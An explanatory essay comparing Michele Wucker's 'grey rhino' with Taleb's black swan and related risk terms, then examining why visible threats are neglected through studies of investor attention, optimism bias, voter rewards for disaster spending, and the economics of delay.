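This is a fair complaint about popular usage, but Taleb himself never offered such an excuse. Before the crisis, he wrote in *The Black Swan* that the mortgage company Fannie Mae seemed to be "sitting on a barrel of dynamite". He later wrote on his website that a banking crisis was unavoidable and "NOT A BLACK SWAN", comparing it to the crash that a drunk and incompetent pilot will eventually cause. In *Why Did The Crisis of 2008 Happen?*, Taleb (2010) blamed government officials, bankers, regulators, business schools and the committee that awards the Nobel prize in economics, among others. The summary of Wucker's (2019) TED talk,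 *Why we ignore obvious problems*, describes the black swan as an "unforeseeable, unavoidable catastrophe". But "unavoidable" is not one of Taleb's criteria, and his advice on robustness would be pointless if it were.

Still, Taleb's definition leaves room for the excuse because it depends on the observer. If a black swan is whatever lies outside a person's expectations, a banker who didn't expect the 2008 financial crisis can truthfully call it one. Taleb's three criteria don't cover whether the banker should have expected it. Wucker's definition at least raises that question, because it describes a grey rhino as something people ought to see.

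The other complaint is that people can identify a black swan only in hindsight. Insurance Thought Leadership's *COVID-19 Is No Black Swan* says one attraction of the grey rhino is that it does not focus on hindsight. Nobody can list next year's black swans, since naming an event in advance is a sign that somebody expects it. But Taleb thinks people can find out beforehand where they are exposed. For example, a bank can check how much it has borrowed without knowing what will go wrong.

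His third criterion also raises a problem for Wucker. If people always make up explanations that make a surprise seem predictable, they will find neglected warnings after every disaster, even those nobody could have foreseen, and a true black swan will look like a grey rhino in hindsight.

### How several rhinos made the crisis of 2008

Wucker told Jaye that behind every supposed black swan is a "crash" (the zoological word for a group) of grey rhinos. In 2007 and 2008, many people warned about several obvious dangers, which then interacted and created a problem much bigger than any one of them. She considers the result very hard to predict, even though each danger was a matter of "when".

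Taleb gives a fuller list of the crisis's causes. Banks and companies had taken on more debt and complex derivatives, which concealed the risk of rare but enormous losses. Their pay schemes rewarded managers for hiding those risks. Banks relied on a measure called value at risk. A bank could use it to estimate that it had less than a 1 percent chance of losing a million dollars or more in a day, but not to estimate whether such a loss would be 1 million or 5 million. Globalisation and the internet made extreme events matter more, just as economists were promoting theories that understated their importance.

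People may understand a danger perfectly well and still leave it alone because of how they are paid. Suppose a trade earns 10 million dollars in most years but has a 5 percent chance each year of losing 300 million. On average, it loses 5.5 million a year. But a manager who collects a tenth of the profits and pays none of the losses has a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a loss and making 10 million.

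A combination of dangers is also much harder to assess than each danger separately. Suppose three big lenders each have a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If the lenders hold the same kinds of loans and owe one another money, the chance can be as high as 1 in 20. An analyst who studied each lender separately would get the same 5 percent in both cases.

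Some people did look at the connections. Taleb wrote in the book that almost all banks were interrelated and that "when one fails, they all fall". So the interaction was also visible, at least to him, though he did not say when a collapse would happen or how large it would be.

Size may be impossible to predict even when people can see an event coming. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb observes that many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted its magnitude. He describes such extremes with a power law, in which the chance of an event larger than *x* falls in proportion to *x* raised to the power −α. When α is above 1, the average size of the events beyond any threshold *x* is

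average size = x × α / (α − 1)

If α is 2, this average is always twice the threshold. That matches Taleb's figures for war, where a conflict that has killed more than 5 million people should be expected to kill around 10 million, and one that has killed more than 500 million should be expected to kill a billion. If α is 1.5, the average is three times the threshold, and if α is 3, it is one and a half times. Taleb compared more than 40,000 estimates of α from economic data and found that they were typically off by more than 1. So economists might correctly predict a crisis and still have almost no idea how bad it will be.

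This supports a modest version of Wucker's claim, that visible dangers can combine into a disaster whose scale surprises nearly everyone. The claim that there are grey rhinos behind *every* supposed black swan is much harder to defend. Nobody had identified Nipah virus before its first outbreak, so there was no specific warning to neglect. If neglecting the danger of new diseases in general counts, the category is so broad that any disaster could be said to have a grey rhino behind it.

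In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that people should expect regular accidents, whatever the immediate cause. The finance professor Andrew Lo sees the same features in the financial system. But Perrow blamed financial crises more on human conduct than on complexity, and Lo concedes in Kutler's article that "he has a point". If Perrow is right, calling 2008 an unlucky combination understates how much people were responsible for it.

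### Other swans, dragons and elephants

Writers on risk have added many more terms, most of them animals. The table compares six of them with the grey rhino.

| Term | Meaning | How a grey rhino differs |
|---|---|---|
| Grey swan | A rare, extreme event that people can imagine and at least partly model beforehand | It is probable, and people neglect it |
| White swan | An event that is practically certain to anyone who looks | People neglect it |
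| Dragon king | An extreme event too large to fit the pattern of smaller ones, with a cause of its own | It need not break any statistical pattern |
| Elephant in the room | A problem that everyone sees and nobody mentions | People may discuss it openly and still not act |
| Black elephant | A looming disaster that everyone can see and nobody wants to acknowledge | There is hardly any difference |
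| Predictable surprise | An event that surprises people who had all the information they needed to foresee it | It need not surprise anyone |

Taleb's *Glossary* gives earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes as examples of grey swans, which people can take into account to some extent but can't calculate precisely. *Computer-Supported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks* (Leidner, 2015) quotes Taleb's example of a white swan, in which an observer in a helicopter can see heavy trucks approaching a bridge that is too weak for them. This is a grey rhino if somebody could close the bridge and doesn't.

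Leidner, who was designing software that searches the news for risks to companies, ranks risks by how much they would surprise people. Information theory measures the surprise in an event of probability *p* as −log₂ *p*, so an event with a 50 percent chance scores 1 and an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance scores about 10. He suggests that users will often want to filter out the obvious risks. Such a filter would save time but also remove the grey rhinos. Leidner assumes that people at least don't overlook a risk they discuss a lot, but Wucker argues that they can discuss a risk for years and still do nothing about it.

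The physicist Didier Sornette introduced the term "dragon king" in 2009 for outliers such as Paris, which is far too big to fit the pattern formed by the sizes of other French cities. He argues that these outliers have special causes, such as the feedback in a speculative bubble, where rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. If he is right, some dragon kings give measurable signs beforehand, and people could predict a few of the events that Taleb considers unpredictable.

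The difference between elephants and rhinos is less clear than the table suggests. Wucker told Jaye that people talk about grey rhinos but don't act on them, whereas nobody talks about the elephant. By that test, Argentina's debt in 2001 was closer to an elephant, because the bankers would discuss it with her only in private. The black elephant is even harder to distinguish from the grey rhino. The London risk consultant Michael Mainelli defined it for Kutler as a cross between a black swan and an elephant in the room, and Insurance Thought Leadership defines the grey rhino the same way.

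The concept closest to the grey rhino is the predictable surprise, which Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins described in their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*. It has six features. Leaders know that a problem exists and won't solve itself. The problem is getting worse. Fixing it would cost a lot now and bring benefits only later. The cost is certain, but the larger loss it would prevent is not. Most people prefer to leave things as they are. And a small, vocal group profits from inaction and works to prevent a remedy. The book's main examples are the attacks of 11 September and the collapse of Enron, which also appears in Wucker's opening chapter.

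Wucker's idea adds rather little to this explanation. Four of the six features in Bazerman and Watkins's definition are reasons why people fail to act, whereas Wucker's definition includes neglect without giving reasons for it. She does add the five stages of response, and she drops the requirement that anyone be surprised. Many of Greece's creditors expected trouble long before 2012, so "surprise" is the wrong word for what happened to them.

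### Known knowns and unknown unknowns

Another way to classify threats is with the terms Donald Rumsfeld made famous as US defence secretary. A "known known" is something people are aware of and understand, a "known unknown" is something they are aware of but don't understand, and an "unknown unknown" is something they aren't aware of. Analysts often add the fourth combination, "unknown knowns".

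The grey rhino has no settled place in the matrix of knowns and unknowns. *The future of pharmaceuticals* (Ostrovska, 2026) classes grey rhinos as known knowns, with ageing populations and antibiotic resistance among the examples. It classes black elephants as known unknowns and describes them as highly probable, high-impact threats that experts recognise but decision-makers don't sufficiently address, which is very nearly Wucker's definition of a grey rhino. As a result, gaps in pandemic preparation appear in one category and emerging infections in another.

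Ostrovska classes the "black jellyfish", an ordinary-looking development that escalates through feedback, as an unknown known. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek used "unknown knowns" differently, for things that people know but won't admit to knowing. His sense fits a grey rhino that people are denying. Barth and Schreft define a grey swan as a large event that people know is possible but don't know the probability of. Many grey rhinos, including Wucker's unidentified ones, would meet that definition and would count as known unknowns.

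Definitions of the swans also vary. Barth and Schreft use "white swan" for large events that are unlikely but well understood, Taleb applies it to an overloaded bridge that is sure to collapse, and Aon uses it for everyday events of moderate impact. Aon calls the attacks of 11 September a grey swan because the threat of a major al-Qaeda attack was well known, while Barth and Schreft call them a black swan. These disagreements are partly about words, but they also depend on which fact one is classifying. In 2001 American officials knew that al-Qaeda wanted to attack but did not know the date or the method. A grey rhino often combines a known danger with an unknown date, so it can be classified either way.

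How people classify a threat can affect policy. Barth and Schreft point out that insurers can price a danger whose odds they know but can't sell cover against an event nobody has imagined. A government that treats a familiar danger as an unknown unknown may build up general reserves and overlook a cheap, specific remedy.

### Mainelli's objection

Mainelli thinks the animal terms add nothing to the mathematics. A probability distribution gives the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Anyone who has the distribution for a risk, he argues, is "merely describing it with all these animal phrases". Normal events fall where the probability is concentrated, and abnormal ones fall far out in the tail.

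This is a good objection to white and grey swans, which differ mostly in how likely they are, but it is less convincing against black swans. Taleb replies in *The Fourth Quadrant* that people observe only events, never the distribution behind them, and that many different curves fit the same events. He reckons it takes about 3,000 days of data to estimate the frequency of a once-in-1,000-days event. By the same ratio, a once-in-200-years event would need 600 years of records, and an event that has never happened might not be on the curve.

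The grey rhino escapes the objection for another reason. Neglect depends on how people respond to a threat, given what they could do about it. Suppose two towns each face a 2 percent annual chance of a flood that would cost 100 million dollars, an expected loss of 2 million a year. In one town, a flood wall that would remove the risk would cost 500,000 dollars a year, and the council refuses to pay for it. In the other, the cheapest such wall would cost 20 million a year. The two towns have the same distribution of flood losses, but only the first is neglecting its flood risk. We can tell them apart only if we know what the remedies cost and who could have paid for them.

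People can respond differently to the same probability depending on how it is described. Taleb reports experiments with the psychologist Dan Goldstein in which people took more risk when told that a loss would come "once every thirty years" than when told that it had a 3 percent chance each year. The two descriptions are almost equivalent, so the distribution of losses can't explain the difference.

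Mainelli partly concedes the point. He told Kutler that risk analysts had classified pandemics correctly, but that people who could have acted then ignored them. He suggested that the problem may be in assigning responsibility and resources. This is close to what Wucker means by a grey rhino.

### A formal model of misjudged risk

In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, a paper on the safety of machine-learning systems, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to model human misjudgement mathematically. Designers of these systems usually assume that black swans arise because the environment changes. Lee and colleagues argue that they can also arise in a world whose rules never change, if people misjudge how likely an event is and how much harm it would do.

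Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard description of a series of choices. It consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and a reward or loss for each step. They compare the real process with a distorted version in a person's mind. Let *R* be the true value of an outcome, which is negative for a loss, and *P* its true probability. The person perceives these as *R′* and *P′*. In simplified notation, the outcome is a black swan of this kind if

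R − R′ < −C and P′ = 0, while 0 < P < ε

where *C* is a large number and ε is a small one. The loss is much worse than the person believes, and the person treats as impossible something that has a small chance of happening.

In one of the paper's examples, a person faces a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000. The expected loss is $10, yet most people would pay $15 for insurance, so they give the small chance too much weight. Someone who rounds 1 percent down to zero makes the opposite mistake and will refuse to pay even $1.

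Lee and colleagues prove that more experience does not correct the distortion. As the person gathers data, their estimates converge on the distorted version of the world, and under certain conditions a gap between that version and the real one always remains. The turkey, by contrast, perceives every meal correctly, but its record is too short. A record covering several Thanksgivings would correct its expectations.

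The paper's main real-world example is less persuasive. Lee and colleagues say the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt within 72 hours without any precursor, and that only investors' perception of the bank had changed. But the collapse of Bear Stearns, a smaller rival, six months earlier was a fairly conspicuous precursor.

The model also covers only rare events that people consider impossible, whereas a grey rhino is probable and at least some people know it. Neglect doesn't require any distortion, since the Argentine bankers of 2001 saw the danger clearly and still kept quiet.

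## Denial and muddling: why a visible threat is put off

Denial and muddling both leave a threat unaddressed, but people who are muddling accept that the threat is real and their own. The Argentine bankers who privately told Wucker that the country needed a write-down had accepted the threat, so they were muddling, although their public silence looked like denial.

An observer can usually tell denial from muddling by what people argue about. People in denial argue about the danger itself. They question the forecast, avoid the evidence or say the problem is somebody else's, and nobody has drawn up a plan. People who are muddling have entered the danger in a risk register, appointed a committee and may give speeches about it, but they argue about the cost and timing and keep postponing the deadline.

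The New Orleans levees are a clear case of muddling. Officials knew the city could flood, and the federal government expanded its flood protection work there after Hurricane Betsy struck in 1965. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, report that the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, before the work was finished.

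Climate change has met with denial and muddling at the same time. In her 2016 talk, Wucker said that some parties were still in denial about it, while others had entrenched interests in not addressing it.

In his review for Investing by the Books, Larsson reads Wucker as saying that denial has mainly psychological causes, while the causes of muddling are more social and institutional. If so, better evidence may end denial, which rests on a mistaken belief, but it will do much less against muddling, because people who are muddling already accept that the threat is real. Officials already knew of the danger to New Orleans, for example, and would have been more likely to finish the levees if they had faced consequences for waiting than if they had received another report.

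### Avoiding bad news

Wucker, following Kübler-Ross, treats denial as a defence that gives people time to absorb a shock and becomes a problem only when it lasts too long. People can prolong it by avoiding more information about the threat.

Economists have studied this by tracking when investors check their accounts. In *The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009), an investor hears that the market has fallen but doesn't yet know how much her own shares have lost. She could find out in a minute for free, but knowing about a loss hurts more than suspecting one, so she may prefer to wait. The paper found that Scandinavian and American investors looked at their portfolios more often in rising markets than in flat or falling ones.

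Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, using daily records for 2007 and 2008 from 1,168,309 retirement accounts at the investment company Vanguard. They concentrated on a random sample of 100,000 people who received no paper statements and so had to log in to see their balance. Logins were 9.5 percent lower on the day after the Dow Jones index fell than on the day after it rose. People who held only bonds logged in more when shares were falling, as one would expect if investors look when they hope for good news.

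The investors also logged in for reasons other than trading. The median investor logged in on 36 days in the two years, but half of the investors traded on one day at most.

A 9.5 percent drop in logins is modest, since most of the people who would have looked still did. The drop also disappeared after large losses. Logins were higher after a one-day fall of more than about 3 percent than after a day with no change, and many people checked their accounts during the crash of late 2008. Looking away may not have harmed investors, either. Sicherman and colleagues point out that investors who don't look can't sell in a panic at the bottom of the market. But an engineer who avoids a bridge's inspection report gets no such benefit.

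Later work makes it less certain that information ends denial. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) used a British stockbroker's records to study people who already knew how their shares had done. Because the market was closed at the weekend, those who had logged in on a Saturday had nothing new to learn by logging in again on the Sunday. They were more likely to do so if a share they had recently bought had gained on the Friday.

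In one experiment, the same researchers emailed investors the recent performance of one of their shares and offered to pay them to answer questions about it. People whose share had risen were 20.8 percent more likely to accept than those whose share had fallen. In a second experiment, doubling the payment made less difference than whether the share had risen or fallen. So people will give up money to avoid thinking about a loss they know about. Similarly, someone may read a warning and still avoid the subject.

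### Other people's misfortunes

People can also accept that a danger is real and still think it will happen to somebody else. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) describes a task that the psychologist Tali Sharot and her colleagues have used to study this. Participants estimate their own chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or lung cancer. They then see how common each one is among people like them, and later estimate their chances again.

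In many experiments, people who learned the true chance of a misfortune moved their estimates further towards it when the news was good than when it was bad. For example, a true chance of 30 percent is good news to someone who guessed 50 percent and bad news to someone who guessed 10 percent, though both were wrong by 20 points.

Shah and colleagues argued that the design of the task produced this result. They objected, among other things, to how researchers sorted the answers into good and bad news. Suppose a man puts his own chance of being robbed at 10 percent and other people's at 40 percent, then learns that the true average is 30 percent. The original method counts this as bad news because 30 is more than 10, but it is good news because robbery is rarer than he thought. Garrett and Sharot replied that in two earlier studies researchers had asked for both estimates, sorted the answers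 correctly, and still found the bias.

Shah and colleagues also found that the pattern reversed for pleasant events, where people responded more to bad news. Garrett and Sharot attribute the reversal to the list of events. If most events on a list are rare, people who guess too high have further to move than people who guess too low. Their simulation, which picked random numbers and assumed no psychology, produced the same reversal. When they used everyday events with an average frequency near 50 percent, participants responded more to good news about both pleasant and unpleasant events. These results answer the objection, but they also show how easily the task can make a bias appear where none exists.

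The debate then turned to neutral events. If people lower their estimates more readily than they raise them even for events they don't care about, their apparent optimism about misfortunes may not be optimism. Burton and colleagues reported this pattern in 2022. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tested 100 people on 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and found no difference in how readily they raised and lowered their estimates.

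Both of these replies come from researchers defending their own method, but they have some support from elsewhere. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, 27 people revised their estimates about one percentage point less after bad news than after good news. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, they should have revised them about one point more.

A bias of that size would delay people's response to a threat but wouldn't stop them from seeing it, and it doesn't appear everywhere. In the first study in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, about 43 percent of some 110 participants gave more weight to good news when updating their beliefs about the climate, and 48 percent gave more weight to bad news, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The research on misfortunes is therefore better evidence about a homeowner who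 thinks a flood will miss her street than about a minister assessing a national threat.

### Silence in a group

Boards and cabinets can stay in denial even when their members have doubts. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for one version of this, in which a close-knit group values agreement so highly that it stops testing its decisions.

Suppose that each of eight directors privately doubts the company's accounts but will speak only if somebody else speaks first. Nobody does, and each director takes the other seven's silence as evidence that the accounts are sound, so all eight leave the meeting more confident than they should be. One blunt question could have brought out their doubts, which is why Wucker advises companies to ask who takes part in decisions and how open those people are to news they don't want to hear.

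### Why an official waits

People can muddle without making any of these errors. For example, a disaster might cost 100, in any unit, and have a 2 percent chance of happening each year, while removing the threat permanently would cost 10. The expected saving over a given period is 100 multiplied by the chance that the disaster happens in that period.

| Period | Chance of the disaster | Expected saving | Saving minus the cost of 10 |
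|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7.8% | 7.8 | −2.2 |
| 6 years | 11.4% | 11.4 | +1.4 |
| 8 years | 14.9% | 14.9 | +4.9 |
| 20 years | 33.2% | 33.2 | +23.2 |

An official who counts only what happens during her four-year term would spend 10 to save about 8, so she waits. The remedy takes a little over five years to recover its cost. The public will still be there in twenty years, so it should spend the 10 to save about 33, or about 23 if future losses count for 4 percent less with each year of delay. The official and the public agree on the hazard, the damage and the price, and differ only in how far ahead they look.

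Each of her successors faces the same calculation. Five officials in a row can each make a sensible choice for their own term and together leave the public with a one-in-three chance of disaster. A more accurate forecast would help only if it showed that the annual hazard was above about 2.6 percent, the point at which the remedy would pay for itself within a single term.

Spreading the cost would help, though. If the government borrows the 10 at 4 percent interest and repays it over twenty years, the payments come to about 3 in each four-year term. The official now has a reason to go ahead, because paying 3 saves about 8. California voters approved 4.1 billion dollars in bonds for flood defences in 2006, with 64 percent in favour. But the vote came a year after Hurricane Katrina, and experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" before the hurricane.

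### What voters reward

The official might still act if voters would reward her for it at the polls. Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters do this by comparing federal spending in American counties with the vote for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, paid after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods doesn't distort the result.

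Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief, but they could detect no votes won by spending on preparedness. When relief in a county rose from 1 dollar to 10 dollars a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. They estimated that each extra vote cost roughly 27,000 dollars of relief. Over the period they studied, the federal government spent about 3 billion dollars a year on relief and 195 million on preparedness.

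Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness spending. A 1 percent increase over two election cycles cost $6.7 million and was followed by about $49 million less damage in the next cycle, a saving of $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because levees and plans last for more than one cycle, they put the total value of a dollar at about $15, after allowing for interest and wear.

The 15-dollar figure is imprecise. The statistical margin on the estimate for a single cycle runs from about 1.60 to 13 dollars, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The 15 dollars is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund. If they fund the best projects first, the next dollar will save less than the last one did.

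The clearest pattern in the voting results is that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Money for clearing debris, which helps everybody a little, won no votes. The results don't fit the idea that voters have short memories, because relief won about as many votes when the researchers counted only the year before the election as when they counted all three years before it. Confusion about who deserved the credit probably doesn't explain why voters ignored preparedness either, since they also ignored projects that began and ended within one president's term.

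Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent would put relief first. The researchers also described a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention increased people's willingness to vote for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did.

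It is easy to support prevention in a survey, and this survey's respondents were not chosen at random, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at referendums. Between 1990 and 2022, voters passed 9 of the 11 disaster preparedness measures that state legislatures put to them (82 percent), against 75 percent of comparable measures on all subjects. One more defeat would have erased the difference, but voters do seem willing to pay for prevention when asked directly.

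Both sets of findings can be right. The survey told people what the governor had spent, whereas few real voters know how much their government spends on flood control, though they do notice a relief cheque. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise preventive work, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward it.

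The results of a programme called Project Impact suggest that publicity may matter. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of 500,000 or 1 million dollars each and involved local businesses and residents in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those places between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. They warn that the communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled Project Impact on the day of the 2001 earthquake near Seattle, where the programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

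Information about the remedy can therefore help reduce muddling. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in which living through disasters did not make people more supportive of preparedness spending. Opposition came more from not knowing its advantages over relief. The researchers, Bechtel and Mannino, also asked people to divide 100 million dollars between preparedness and relief. The median answer gave 48 million to preparedness, which suggests that the public does not care only about relief.

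Voters may also have a good reason to distrust a politician who spends heavily on prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which politicians know their own motives and voters don't. In it, even fully rational voters who know that their government spends too little on prevention can keep re-electing it, and would punish a politician who spent more. One interpretation is that voters can't easily tell a useful flood wall from a favour to a builder until the flood comes. But the people Gilens and colleagues surveyed did not find the risk of corruption an especially strong reason to prefer relief to prevention.

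In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials that prevention spending is unlikely to cause a backlash if it isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain what losses it is meant to avoid. Those conditions would also address much of the distrust in Gailmard and Patty's model.

### Shared benefits, blame and profit

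Even people who look twenty years ahead may leave a threat alone if others would share the benefit of removing it. Suppose the disaster costing 100 would fall equally on ten companies. Each has an expected loss of 3.3 over twenty years, so none will pay the full 10 to remove the threat. All ten would come out ahead if they contributed 1 each, but each would do better still if the other nine paid, so they may spend years discussing who should contribute.

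A company is more likely to act on a shared threat when it sees that it could lose a lot itself. Wucker interviewed the brewers SABMiller and MillerCoors about water shortages, which threaten whole regions. For them, she said, the business case was "no water, no beer". She has found that companies are likely to act when somebody puts a problem in clear financial terms.

Fear of blame can also make waiting safer for an official. Suppose our official has a remedy with a one-in-five chance of failing in public, and that failure would end her career as surely as the disaster would. If she acts, she has at least a 20 percent chance of losing her career, compared with about 8 percent if she waits. The disaster would do ten times as much harm to the public as the failed remedy, but that difference doesn't affect her career. She would also take all the blame for a failed remedy, whereas she could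 share the blame for a disaster with every predecessor who waited.

Some people profit from delay, as Argentina's banks did from their fees. Kodak invented the digital camera but did not pursue it, because it would have taken sales from the company's film business. Each year of delay brought another year of profit from film. Even with an excellent forecast of the digital market, Kodak's managers would still have had to choose between a certain profit now and an uncertain one later.

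### When waiting is the right choice

In a 1959 article, *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy through small changes, which many people regarded as a failure to plan. He argued that officials can't list every goal, compare every policy and work out all the consequences, because they know too little and disagree about the goals. But they can compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and correct it when it goes wrong, since small mistakes are easier to undo than large ones.

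Lindblom's officials do act, though, while people muddling in Wucker's sense put off acting. His argument supports a city that raises its levees a little each year and learns from each flood, but not one that commissions a fourth study of the same levees. Small steps also work badly if the first sign of a mistake is the disaster itself, or if a remedy is useless until it is complete, as a flood wall with a gap in it may be.

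Wucker herself says that "there are some times when muddling is good". A large change sometimes depends on smaller ones that have to come first. She cites research on economic reforms in Latin America and Eastern Europe suggesting that countries did better if they moved slowly and established the rule of law before freeing their markets. The evidence is mixed, however, since Poland freed most prices almost overnight in 1990 and became one of Eastern Europe's most successful economies.

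Waiting can also be worthwhile if it yields information. Suppose the disaster still costs 100 and the remedy 10, but the annual hazard seems equally likely to be 2 percent or zero, and a one-year study would settle which. Over twenty years, acting at once has an expected saving of 16.6 and costs 10, for a net gain of 6.6. If the government waits for the study and pays only if the hazard is real, the expected saving falls to 15.6, because the disaster might happen during the year. But the expected cost falls to 5, so the net gain is 10.6, which is 4 more than the gain from acting at once.

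By the same calculation, delay would stop being reasonable if the study took a little over five years, because the expected damage while waiting would cancel out the money saved. Delay is also unreasonable if nobody is studying the hazard, because waiting then brings no information. In that case, the government saves a year's interest on the 10 (0.4 at 4 percent) and accepts an expected loss of 1 if it still thinks the hazard may be zero, or 2 if it knows the hazard is real.

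A delay is therefore defensible while people are using it to learn something that could change the decision or to prepare something the remedy needs, provided this is worth more than the damage they risk by waiting. People who defend a delay should be able to say what they are waiting for and when they expect it. If every possible answer would lead to the same decision, they have no reason to wait for the answer. If the remedy will soon become impossible or far more expensive, they have less time than they would estimate from the annual hazard alone.

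### Triggers agreed in advance

Wucker's remedy for delay is to agree in advance on alarms and automatic responses, with more alarms triggered as a threat grows. American stock exchanges have a simple version, so nobody has to decide during a crash whether the fall is serious enough to halt trading. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes, and if it falls 20 percent, trading ends for the day.

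For the uncertain hazard, the government could agree at the start that the study will report within a year and that building will begin if the annual hazard is above 0.5 percent. At that rate, a remedy costing 10 roughly pays for itself over twenty years. The agreement should also name who will build the defence and set the money aside, because otherwise a result above the threshold will lead only to more discussion.

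A trigger of this kind addresses several causes of muddling. Officials may agree to it more easily than to the spending itself, because they don't yet know whether they will have to pay. Whoever is in office when the threshold is crossed can say she is following a rule, so she takes less of the blame if the remedy disappoints. The trigger also makes delay visible, since anyone can check whether the government has done what it promised.

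Triggers have weaknesses too. A later government can repeal the rule or refuse the money. People who would have to pay may dispute the measurement, so someone else should do the measuring. Larsson warns that it isn't always easy to use past experience to design automatic systems for future events. A threshold based on the last flood may be useless against a different kind of flood.

Some threats give no usable warning. The Cascadia fault is so quiet that a government waiting for a warning sign might not get one before the earthquake. For a threat like that, the trigger for action has to be a date. For example, if a city hasn't finished its review of unsafe schools by the end of next year, it starts strengthening the oldest ones anyway.

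## Diagnosis, panic and late action, and whether the stages are real

A city that has promised to strengthen its oldest schools still has to find out which ones would collapse and why. Wucker calls this search for causes and remedies "diagnosis."

Different diagnoses call for different remedies. In early 2016 oil was cheap, and energy price shocks were on a widely read list of likely, high-impact risks. Wucker argued in a World Economic Forum article that the price swings were only a symptom of the real grey rhino, the painful shift from fossil fuels to newer sources of energy. A government that agrees with her might retrain oil workers and look for new sources of tax revenue, while one that sees the swings as the threat might build up reserves of oil and money. Reserves also proved useful when oil rose above 100 dollars a barrel after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a shock that had little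 to do with the decline of fossil fuels.

The search for deeper causes can go on indefinitely. Wucker traced the refugee crisis of the time to violence in Syria and elsewhere, and then traced the region's unrest to the linked problems of her "Chimera-Rhino", such as inequality and water shortages. These may all be real causes, but a country that tried to fix them before housing any refugees would take decades to house anyone. Many remedies work without addressing the root of the problem, as when a flood wall protects a town even if no one knows why the storms are getting worse.

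Diagnosis can therefore become another way to delay, as Larsson warns in his review for Investing by the Books. This kind of delay is harder to recognise than muddling, because people who commission studies are visibly working on the problem and can truthfully say that some questions remain open.

A calculation shows how long it is worth searching for the cause. Take the disaster that would cost 100 and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. Suppose it has one of two causes that seem equally likely, and removing either costs 10. The table gives the results over twenty years, assuming the search itself is free.

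| Choice | Expected saving | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the cause and remove it now | 16.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Remove both possible causes now | 33.2 | 20 | 13.2 |
| Study for one year, then remove the right one | 31.2 | 10 | 21.2 |
| Study for three years, then remove the right one | 27.4 | 10 | 17.4 |
| Study for six years, then remove the right one | 21.8 | 10 | 11.8 |

A year of study is well worth the wait, but if the study takes much more than five years, the government would have done better to pay for both remedies at the start, even though one was useless. When remedies cost little compared with the damage, people can afford to act before they agree on the cause.

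A completed diagnosis doesn't guarantee action either. Wucker wrote that the solutions to climate change were clear and that ignoring it would cost more than solving it. If so, governments that still delayed had finished the diagnosis and gone back to muddling.

### What people do when danger is close

Wucker says that panic pushes people to act but spoils their judgement. She illustrated this for the Carnegie Council with Chicken Little, who is so frightened by a falling acorn that he runs into a wolf's mouth. Her political example was Europe's response to refugees. She thought populists who wanted to close the borders were offering a false solution that Islamist militants could exploit. If she is right, people tend to act when the cheapest remedies are gone and they have little time to compare the others.

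Sociologists who study disasters have looked hard for panic and found very little. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) distinguishes two common meanings of the word: extreme, groundless fear, and headlong flight in which people abandon even the strongest social rules and parents may leave their children behind. He concludes that such flight is very rare, even where one might expect it.

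Some famous reports of mass panic were largely false. When an American radio play about an invasion from Mars aired in 1938, only about 12 percent of the audience thought it might be real news, and the stories of crowds fleeing their homes came mostly from sensational newspaper coverage. Decades later, a Swedish station broadcast a fictitious report of a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were describing widespread panic. When researchers surveyed the audience, they found that fewer than 10 percent had believed the report at all, fewer than 1 percent had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

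People in real danger also behave better than is commonly believed. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) describes the sociologist Norris Johnson's research on a 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in a room with three exits, one of which led towards the fire. Most of them lined up calmly at the other two. When smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they didn't attack the people in front of them. Clarke thinks more of them would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

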